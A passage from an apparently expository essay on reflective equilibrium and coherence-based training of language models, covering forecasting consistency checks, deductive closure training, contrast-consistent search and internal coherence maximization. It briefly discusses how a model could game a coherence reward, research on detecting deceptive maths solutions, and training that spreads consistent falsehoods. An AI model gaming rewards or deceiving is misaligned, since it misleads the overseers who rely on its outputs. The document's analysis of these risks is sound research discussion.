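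Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their model so that every agent is certain to reach some equilibrium, but the agents still tended to diverge. They diverged less when they shared intuitions, starting rules or ways of handling conflicts, though even agents with a great deal in common could diverge. The model has 128 non-trivial rules, and two otherwise identical agents can move towards different ones if, early on, one discards an intuition and the other changes its rule instead. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree because people talk to each other. In a later model, which Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) summarise in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*, agents could see how others had classified a case, and groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on one principle. Such agreement is weaker evidence for the principle than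 independent agreement would be, because the agents influenced each other.

Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, applied a version of the Beisbart model to Rawls's hope for a limited political agreement. Each of 70,000 simulated runs involved four general moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political conception of justice. When all four doctrines implied the conception, the agent ended up accepting it in 74.5% of runs. When none of them had any bearing on it, the agent never accepted it. This fits Rawls's assumption that people's moral doctrines must support the shared conception and not merely tolerate it. But the model's setup nearly guaranteed the second result, because the agents started with no political judgments and could only reach the conception through a doctrine. Lohse proposes adding political judgments for this reason.

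Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues also summarise, would change which judgments go into the method. If Maya learns that people as well placed as she is reject one of her judgments, she can no longer treat it as a considered judgment and should leave it out. That would remove many of the differences that lead people to different equilibria. Tersman accepts that this leaves fewer judgments for choosing between theories. This could be a serious drawback for trolley problems, since the disputed judgments are the ones that distinguish the rival principles.

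The philosopher Finnur Dellsén replaces the score with probabilities. As Brun and colleagues describe it, a person is in equilibrium if their credences obey the laws of probability and they accept only what follows from the comprehensive theory to which they give the highest credence. A comprehensive theory is one that answers every question at issue. The result now depends on the person's credences instead of the three weights. Suppose Maya's credences in three such theories are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 (again invented). She accepts the first, although she thinks it more likely false than true, and a small shift in her credences would move her to the second. Dellsén's account describes equilibrium but not how someone with incoherent credences should reach it.

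### From simulated agents to language models

Gregor Betz, one of the designers of the formal model, applied the idea to language models in a 2022 paper with Kyle Richardson. They trained models on artificial texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The trained models still contradicted themselves, because their answers roughly followed the share of authors who held each belief. The trolley claims show how this can happen. Suppose three authors all accept (d), that like cases get like verdicts, but each rejects a different one of (a), (b) and (c) and accepts the other two. Each author is consistent, but two of the three accept each of (a), (b) and (c), so a model that follows the majority on each claim accepts all four and contradicts itself.

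Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own output with a method inspired by reflective equilibrium, and this reduced the contradictions. It is an early demonstration that such training can make a language model more consistent. In the example of the three authors, however, the votes are symmetrical, so the text gives no reason to give up one of the three disputed claims rather than another.

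Others have proposed using the method but have not run it. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) suggests combining it with software that monitors and adjusts its own operation. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy argues that developers already follow something like it. In his comparison, pretraining text corresponds to initial judgments, human feedback to considered judgments, and both a developer's written principles and the behaviour that training produces to moral principles. His background theories include ethical theories, law and psychology. His main example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution.

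The comparison with reflective equilibrium works best for the development process as a whole, because the people involved go back and forth between cases and principles. Human raters filter out some of the worst of what a model has picked up from its training text. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, produces something like counterexamples, and developers respond by changing the training or the rules.

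The likeness is weaker inside the training run. In the Beisbart model, principles and judgments can overturn each other. In ordinary training, the ratings and the constitution stay fixed while the language model's parameters change to fit them. Brophy considers fixed constitutions the main shortfall and wants conflicts with particular cases to be able to force a revision. Another problem is that his mapping places the constitution among both the principles and the background theories. Daniels wanted background theories to have support of their own, and the constitution can't independently support itself.

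Brophy's remedy includes a score for how well a model's judgments, principles and background theories fit together. The score could serve as a "moral loss function", a quantity that training would reduce. If the score stayed poor, people would review the constitution. Brophy warns that such a score could oversimplify the ethical theories it encodes, and he reports no experiments. A developer who used the score would also have to choose its weights, as in the trolley table.

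The first practical problem with running the full procedure in a language model would be the number of possible positions. An agent can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, so seven sentences allow 2,187 positions and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Freivogel notes that one detailed application of the method, to a precautionary principle, involved more than a hundred elements. Lohse's version changes one sentence at a time, which for twenty sentences leaves about forty options at each step instead of billions. In earlier tests it did as well as the original, but only where every argument had a single premise, and the argument from (a), (c) and (d) to the denial of (b) has three.

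Using Z as a training reward would also invite reward hacking. If the language model supplies its own starting commitments, it can supply just one, that the bystander may divert the trolley, and then adopt that sentence as its only principle. It would get the maximum score for account, systematicity and faithfulness without doing any philosophical reasoning. To prevent this, a developer would have to fix a wide range of starting commitments, and the list of sentences, before training. The developer would also have to fix the arguments that connect the sentences, because a model that supplies its own could include an argument from its chosen principle to whatever verdicts it already gives.

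## Does repairing incoherent probabilities bring them closer to the truth?

The Beisbart formula for reflective equilibrium has no term for truth. For credences, however, de Finetti proved that if a set is incoherent, meaning that it breaks the laws of probability, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used a result of this kind to argue that people ought to have coherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes such arguments from Dutch book arguments because they appeal to accuracy alone, so they apply even to someone who never bets.

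### A small guarantee

One can measure the error of a credence by squaring its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in the claim that one may divert the trolley and 0.6 in its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Lowering both credences to 0.5 brings the total down to 0.50 either way. In general, if the credences are p and q, shifting both by the same amount until they sum to 1 reduces the total error by

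(p + q − 1)² / 2

which is 0.02 in this example.

Credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation are just as coherent as 0.5 in each, but their total squared error is 0.02 if the claim is true and 1.62 if it is false. A coherent repair is certain to be more accurate than credences of 0.6 and 0.6 only if the new credence in the claim is between about 0.49 and 0.51. Once the credences are coherent, the theorem gives no reason to change them further, because no other set is more accurate in every case.

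The same thing happens with the four trolley claims, which cannot all be true. Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.8 in each. The table gives the total error after three repairs, all of them coherent:

| Credences in (a), (b), (c), (d) | If only (b) is false | If only (a) is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 (incoherent) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
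| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering every credence to 0.75 improves accuracy no matter which claims are false. Lowering only the credence in (b) improves accuracy a lot if (b) is false but reduces it if (a) is false. So the repair that is guaranteed to improve accuracy makes the model slightly less sure of every claim and doesn't help settle the philosophical dispute.

Even the repair that is guaranteed to reduce total error can make a particular credence less accurate. If the model lowers its credences in a claim and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.5 each, and the claim is true, the squared error of its credence in the claim rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total still falls because the error of its credence in the negation falls by more.

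Whether a repair is safe also depends on how error is measured. For credences of 0.89 in a claim and 0.01 in its negation, the nearest coherent pair by squared error is 0.94 and 0.06. The logarithmic measure that Paleka and colleagues use gives about 0.966 and 0.034. If the claim is false, the second repair raises the squared error from 1.77 to 1.87.

### Becoming less incoherent

Training is unlikely to make a model perfectly coherent, so it matters whether partial progress helps. Some earlier results indicated that approximating coherence improves accuracy, and others that it reduces vulnerability to Dutch books. In 2018, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that one adjustment can do both, which had been an open question.

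Moving credences in a straight line towards a coherent set that is certain to be more accurate reduces both their total error and the guaranteed betting loss. For example, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.55, which lowers the total error from 0.52 to 0.505 and halves the guaranteed loss. But credences of 0.8 and 0.3 also sum to 1.1, so they are as incoherent as 0.55 and 0.55, and their total error is 1.13 if the claim is false. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises Staffel's later book as showing that *some* way of nudging credences towards coherence is guaranteed to help. A reward that measures only the remaining incoherence would not favour that way over others that reduce incoherence equally.

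If training could adjust the two credences directly, a penalty of (p + q − 1)² would push both by the same amount, which is the safe direction. In practice, training adjusts the model's parameters, and a change that lowers the credence in the negation may barely affect the credence in the claim, or even raise it. The penalty can therefore shrink while the credences move in an unsafe direction.

Partial coherence may also fail to last. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that an incoherent person who updates in the standard Bayesian way can become more or less coherent depending on the evidence. Suppose someone's credence is 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, 0.3 that it will rain and the match will go ahead, and 0.1 that it will rain and the match won't go ahead. The last two should add up to 0.5, but they fall short by 0.1. If it rains, the person divides each by 0.5, which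 gives credences of 0.6 that the match will go ahead and 0.2 that it won't. These should add up to 1, but they fall short by 0.2. If it stays dry, the flaw in their credences about rain may never matter.

### Forecasters and their outcomes

Forecasting is a good place to test whether coherence improves accuracy because the outcomes eventually become known. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using consistency checks to find errors in systems that people cannot grade. One system tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays chess far better than any human but still gives inconsistent evaluations. The test used 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board produces an equivalent position. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the program's evaluations of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases.

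They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions about future events, using four consistency checks. Forecasts for an event and its negation had to sum to 1, and paraphrases had to get the same forecast. Forecasts of quantities that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, could not fall over time, and conditional forecasts had to obey Bayes' rule. GPT-4 strongly violated each of the first three checks in 11–16% of cases and Bayes' rule in 59%. When the researchers prompted it to consider each question alongside its negation, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Most of the events were years away, so nobody could yet tell whether the more consistent forecasts were more accurate.

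Paleka and colleagues filled that gap in 2024 by testing forecasters on questions that had already resolved, 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared error. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The best predictor of accuracy was a check that the credence in P, multiplied by the credence in Q given P, equals the credence in both P and Q. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with error on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation rule, that the credences in P and not-P sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to be somewhat less accurate.

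Across all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49 by the betting measure, and 0.85 and 0.66 by a second measure that allows for sampling noise. Some of this reflects the models' general ability. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam with no forecasting in it, also correlated with their forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38.

Next came the more relevant experiment, in which Paleka and colleagues patched a forecaster to make it consistent. For each question, the patched version of GPT-4o-mini also forecast logically related questions, then replaced its original forecast with the one that removed the conflict. The researchers could repeat this, applying the patch to the patched forecaster. These are the results on news questions after four rounds, or, for the last row, after four related questions in turn:

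| Check used for the patch | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The expected-evidence check requires the credence in P to equal the average of the credences in P given Q and given not Q, weighted by the probabilities of Q and not Q. Each patch fixed the inconsistency it targeted, but the negation patch made the forecaster less consistent overall and about 9% less accurate. The other two helped a little, perhaps because they work much like averaging several forecasts of one question, which often improves accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the patches did not reliably improve accuracy, and warned that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well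 on the checks without forecasting any better.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns the total error over a set of related questions, while the Brier score here covers only the original questions. If the model's forecasts for the negations are much less accurate than its original forecasts, combining the two can make the original forecasts worse.

### Later work on forecasting

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that their forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, was somewhat less accurate on negations, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 on the original questions. To illustrate how a repair can go wrong, they imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the conflict. But if the true chances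 are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair has made it wrong.

Their solution was to let a second model read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts. For each of 1,587 test questions they had about six related ones, such as its negation and stricter versions. They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise the forecasts, using a penalty for inconsistency, a penalty for straying from the original forecasts and, crucially, the real outcomes of earlier events. They then compared it with simpler methods and with versions of itself that lacked one ingredient:

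| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
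| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

Perfect coherence came with a small improvement in accuracy in one case and a loss in another. Removing the inconsistency penalty made no significant difference to accuracy, and neither did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of a single question. Accuracy depended on showing the reasoning to a model that had learned from outcomes how to use it. The penalty was still useful because people who act on forecasts need probabilities that don't conflict.

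Training for accuracy can also produce some coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions did not reward consistency, but it reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks by 15%, although negation errors got worse. Longer reasoning alone does not seem to be enough to produce coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on probability questions with exact answers and found no association between how long a model reasoned and how coherent its credences were.

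Making forecasts more accurate can sometimes make them less coherent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, researches only the first question, and raises that forecast to 0.9. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.26, but the forecasts now sum to 1.4. David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence*, a post for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, that when thinkers have limited time, changes that make their judgments more accurate often make them less coherent past a certain point.

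Incoherent probabilities can still help a forecaster find errors. In January 2026, prices on a prediction market implied that Dallas was more likely to get over 3 inches of rain than over 2. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 detected this and put the chance of more than 2 inches at 22%, when the market price was 98%. The bet against the market paid off. The incoherence showed that at least one price was wrong, but the model also used weather data from outside the market to decide which way to bet.

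### Training a model on what its claims imply

Besides repairing a model's probabilities, a developer can train the model on a consistent set of its own claims. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. The model writes a claim, then other claims that follow from it or contradict it. It estimates how likely each is to be true, and a program picks the most probable combination of "true" and "false" labels that contains no conflict. The model then trains on the result.

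Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" and 0.9 to "Japan had an emperor in 1950". These claims can't both be true, because Meiji died in 1912. This rules out the combination with the highest product of probabilities, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Of the remaining combinations, the most likely is that only the second claim is true, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model therefore learns to reject the claim about Meiji, which it held less firmly.

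On a test of factual claims, this method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 71.7% to 83.5% without any ground-truth labels. Without the search for a consistent combination, accuracy was 77.5%, so the search helped. But training only on the model's own confident claims, with no implications or contradictions, reached 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reinforcing what the model already believed firmly and correctly.

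Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a simplified version helps if the model's starting answers are right often enough and seeing a correct answer to one question makes the model sufficiently more likely to answer a related one correctly. If the starting answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct one must raise the chance of a correct answer by a quarter on average, say from 40% to 50%. The simplified version has no consistency check, so the proof is about learning from related correct answers.

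The method spreads falsehoods just as readily. In another experiment, the researchers supplied invented facts, marked them as true, and trained the model on their implications. With ten such facts, the model answered 41.7% of questions about their indirect consequences in line with those facts, compared with 0.7% after training on the invented facts alone. That is the desired result if the new facts are a genuine update, but the same training can also make a system's beliefs coherent and false. Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use it to produce consistent misinformation.

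Later researchers have mostly used implications to help models absorb information they are given. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and trains on what it wrote. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) also trains on implications produced this way. Neither method requires the model to decide whether the passage is true.

### When no answer arrives

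If there are truths about the trolley cases, the accuracy theorem implies that lowering four credences of 0.8 to 0.75 brings the model closer to those truths overall. A developer can make this repair without knowing what the truths are, but it achieves little.

Deductive closure training would go further, because it marks claims as true or false. Suppose the model's credences in (a) to (d) are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95. If the program applied the same rule to these four claims, it would reject (c), the claim the model is least sure of, and move the model's credences in the others towards certainty. With a slightly different ranking, it would reject (b) and train the model to approve of pushing. A model's confidence is some guide to the truth on questions about emperors, and researchers can check how good a guide it is. In the footbridge case, the ranking may only reflect how often writers sounded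 sure of themselves, and researchers cannot verify the conditions in Akyürek and colleagues' proof.

A model that gives verdicts instead of credences has another way out. If a mistaken belief is worse than a correct one is good, believing both a claim and its negation is certain to be worse than suspending judgment on both. Daoust (2020) argues that accuracy arguments of this kind support avoiding inconsistency but not necessarily being consistent. A model that holds no views about trolleys has avoided inconsistency, and it is no use to anyone who wanted help with the question. (For large sets of claims, believing each one may be reasonable even though some are surely false, which philosophers call the preface paradox.)

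The most promising idea to borrow from forecasting is the trained reconciler, which compares the reasoning behind conflicting answers. A developer could train one on events with known outcomes and then apply it to moral questions. It might well help with their empirical parts, such as whether executing an innocent person would stop a riot. But no outcome can settle whether the side-track and footbridge cases differ in a morally relevant way, so the reconciler wouldn't have learned to judge arguments about that. The developer would again need expert ratings for those arguments.

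## Can a model find true answers by looking for answers that fit together?

A pretrained model learns to continue text by careless writers as well as careful ones, so it may give a wrong answer even when it could produce the correct one. Some researchers try to draw out the correct answers without supplying any themselves. They need a property that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, and the one they have tried most often is that correct answers fit together. If this worked in philosophy, developers could train models without expert ratings of arguments.

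### An early attempt inside the network

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it reads a text. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one statement that answers yes and one that answers no. They then trained a probe, a small formula that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true. The probe never saw a correct answer. It only had to make this quantity small:

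(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probe's probabilities for the yes and no statements. The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across five models and ten datasets, this method, called contrast-consistent search, got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers.

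The method relied on the idea that few features other than truth obey such rules. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups obeys the rules equally well. For example, a probe could answer yes to every question with an even number of words and no to the rest. Its p₊ and p₋ would always be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so its penalty would be zero.

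In practice, what a probe learns therefore depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many of the probes learned which word had been added, and accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance. When the text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates.

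### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for more than consistency. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels each claim in a list "true" or "false" and searches for labels that a pretrained model can infer from one another. The measure of this mutual predictability is

P = the sum, over all claims i, of log p(label i, given claim i and all the other labelled claims)

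The algorithm finds each p by putting the other claims and their labels in the model's prompt and measuring the probability the model gives to the remaining label. Suppose the list contains "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests". If the prompt marks the first claim true, the model will give a high probability to "true" for the second, because the same idea of harmlessness covers both.

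Labels are also easy to predict if every claim gets the same one. To discourage this, ICM counts contradictory pairs, using simple rules such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true. With I for that count, the score is

U = αP − I

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches in steps:

1. Give a few claims, typically eight, random labels and resolve any contradictions.
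2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually shrinks.
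5. Repeat from step 2 until the claims have labels, then train the model on them.

Step 4 lets the search recover from a bad start. The search has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers U by 2 at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

This formula penalizes contradictions very lightly. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, so it penalizes a contradictory pair, which the sum counts twice, about as much as a drop in one label's probability from 52% to 50%. The labels' consistency therefore depends largely on step 3. But step 3, like any check on pairs of claims, would let ICM label all four trolley claims true.

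### How good were the labels?

Wen and colleagues write that their results at first seemed too good to be true. They ran the algorithm again on a file without the correct labels, to be sure that none had leaked in. The table shows accuracy on test questions for Llama 3 models that learned from ICM's labels or from labels people had supplied, with contrast-consistent search for comparison:

| Task | ICM's labels | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
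|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

The supplied labels were the correct answers, except for Alpaca, where each label came from a single human annotator. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

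The blog posts are the most interesting case for philosophy, because human annotators identified the author's gender correctly in only 60% of them. So the method can draw out an ability in the model that is better than that of the people who would otherwise supply the labels. But the model had presumably read many texts that made their author's gender clear, and these would have connected writing styles with gender. Nothing comparable connects the arguments about the footbridge case with the right answer to it.

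Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who always prefers poems that mention the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one did. ICM picked the better poem in each pair no more accurately than chance, because a pretrained model doesn't associate the quality of a poem with the sun. The method can find a concept only if it is already salient in the model.

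*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of ICM's success comes from coherence. Showing models just a couple of examples with random labels, which are not coherent, closed 53–93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Models can learn from examples what kind of task they face, even when the labels are wrong. A simple method that fed a model's own predictions back to it as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83–100% of the gap.

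They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. The TruthfulQA result may be inflated as well. The consistency rule for that dataset required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when both were correct or both were incorrect, so it contained information about the correct labels. Correct labels also had more to offer on a larger scale. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, they added roughly ten percentage points of accuracy, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. (Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size.)

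### Coherence as a short description

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work, based on coherence, which they measure as the log probability of a whole list of answers under a prior model (usually the pretrained one). In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup leads mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But only 17.5% choose mustard and ketchup together, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

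In an efficient code, a message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Mayonnaise for both takes 1.7 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.5. So the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description in the code that the prior model defines. Statisticians often favour hypotheses with short descriptions because long ones are more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

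Qiu and colleagues search for coherent sets of answers by repeatedly picking a question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. A debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument in response to the other's, is the same procedure with only two questions. ICM is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

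### What the theory proves

Suppose a developer has N labelled answers and chooses the set of answers that best balances agreement with the labels against shortness of description. In simplified form, Qiu and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

1 − √((4L + 11.5) / N)

where L is the number of bits the prior model needs to describe the correct answers. If L is 50 and N is 1,000, the guarantee is 54%. If L is 500, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. So a prior model that finds the truth more probable gives a better guarantee. Their main theorem concerns which prior gives the best guarantee against unusually bad outcomes, and the answer is the one closest to the process that generated the data. A pretrained model is usually the nearest available approximation.

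Qiu and colleagues caution that their theorem concerns a lower bound on accuracy, and a method with the best lower bound can still be less accurate than others on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with rival penalties. The theorem also assumes some labelled answers. They have only a conjecture about when a developer can leave out the labels and maximise coherence alone. Their informal argument for it is that the pretrained model already carries the needed information from its training text.

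The definition of accuracy is a bigger problem for philosophy. In the theorem, accuracy is the probability that an answer matches one drawn from the process that generates the data. For maths problems, that process can be a correct answer key. If the process is human writing about ethics, answers are accurate to the extent that they match what people write, and the theorem doesn't connect this with what is right.

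### Small experiments

In the first of their preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues used a Llama model with one billion parameters on sets of 100 GSM8K problems. Over forty rounds of redrawing answers, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Taking the best round of each run gives 45.9%, but picking that round requires the answer key. In a further experiment, accuracy on problems outside the set rose from about 30% to 38–40%. They had to draw half of the new answers without showing the model the current ones, because otherwise some runs collapsed into a narrow range of answers.

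A second experiment tested whether coherence exposes deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and, on instruction, incorrect but convincing ones. A tiny judge model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones. But judging about five related solutions together, rather than separately, raised their probability more when they were honest. The researchers' explanation is that a deceptive solution has to avoid nearby truths that would expose it, so it fits badly with other solutions on the same topic. That is plausible, but GPT-5 had no incentive to make its errors fit together, whereas a model trained on a coherence reward would have one.

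Qiu and colleagues also compared prior models of different kinds and sizes, using eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions. Coherence became a better guide to a chatbot's quality as the prior models grew. This improvement was fastest with pretrained models, slower with models trained for reasoning, and slowest with models trained on human preferences. Qiu and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens the link between coherence and truth. However, they measured quality by each chatbot's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer, so the experiment is better evidence about how coherence relates to popularity than about how it relates to truth.

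Pushing coherence too far can also spoil the answers. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and redrew the answers for 2,048 rounds. The sixteen answers became more alike, with the scientific ones gradually taking on the style of the emotional ones, even though there were fewer emotional ones. One answer called photosynthesis "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers admit that they picked the set-up that showed the effect most clearly.

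### Are false systems improbable?

Qiu and colleagues address the objection that maximising coherence might lead to a coherent but false system, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that most such systems are improbable from the start because the search begins with a pretrained model, which has absorbed a vast amount of knowledge. This is a good answer to Russell's story about Bishop Stubbs, because very little text supports either the hanging or the cover-up.

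The reply rests on a stated assumption that the true set of answers is more coherent under the prior model than an average set, though the truth doesn't have to be the most probable answer to every question. If the assumption is wrong, the search may settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false.

Even when the condition holds, the most probable set of answers can come from a system that few people accept. The system's rarity counts against it only once, while its predictability counts in its favour on every question. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 writers on ethics judge each case separately and give the usual verdict 90% of the time. The remaining writer applies one rule, such as minimising deaths, and gives its verdict 95% of the time. Suppose also that the rule's verdict always differs from the usual one. With 100 questions, the usual verdicts are the most probable set of answers.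 With 128 or more, the rule's verdicts are more probable than the usual ones, and with 200 they are about fifty times more probable.

This happens because the search looks for the single most probable set. If it drew sets in proportion to their probability, it would pick the one-rule writer only about once in a thousand tries. Qiu and colleagues recommend using fewer questions, stopping early and allowing more randomness, all of which would reduce the problem. But they suggest choosing these settings by watching for when accuracy starts to decline, and nobody can measure accuracy on the footbridge case.

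ICM has less protection against rare systems, because mutual predictability doesn't depend on how rare the claims are. If one writer in a thousand believes two strange claims and nobody believes only one of them, each claim is certain given the other, so labelling both true gets a perfect score for mutual predictability. Qiu and colleagues' measure gives the same pair a penalty of about ten bits.

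In ethics, a coherent but false system may not be rare. Qiu and colleagues write that incoherence with new ideas almost always exposes mistaken ideologies, citing the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. But rejecting universal rights also removes the conflict, and some defenders of slavery did reject them. If a model were pretrained only on text from a society where most writers defended slavery, it would assign the defence a high probability, the parts of the defence would predict one another, and a search for coherence would tend to keep it. Ethics is a domain where a system can observe little, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that in such domains greater coherence accompanies weaker contact with reality.

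### Moral questions with agreed answers

ICM does well on moral questions when scored against people's judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments from the public. With each of four open models, at least 81% of ICM's labels agreed with the public's.

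They also used ETHICS, a set of short scenarios sorted by moral framework. For Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 65% to 86%, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions. Those questions are about which of two experiences is more pleasant, so the low score is weak evidence of how well the model understands utilitarianism. ETHICS leaves out ambiguous items and keeps those on which, for example, four out of five annotators agreed, so the footbridge case would be a poor candidate for it.

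The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues shows that pretrained models contain information about common moral opinion and that ICM can bring it out. Their conclusion that the models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning goes beyond this result. The Norm Bank's creators present it as a description of people's views, not as a standard of what is right.

They also tested whether models affirm human rights for 213 social identities, with statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". ICM failed to do so in 4.1% of cases, compared with 9.85% for ordinary chat models. This result needs more caution because "true" is the right label for every statement in the test, so a method that labelled everything true would get a perfect score. Giving every claim the same label is also the known way for mutual predictability to fail.

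### Political leaning instead of truth

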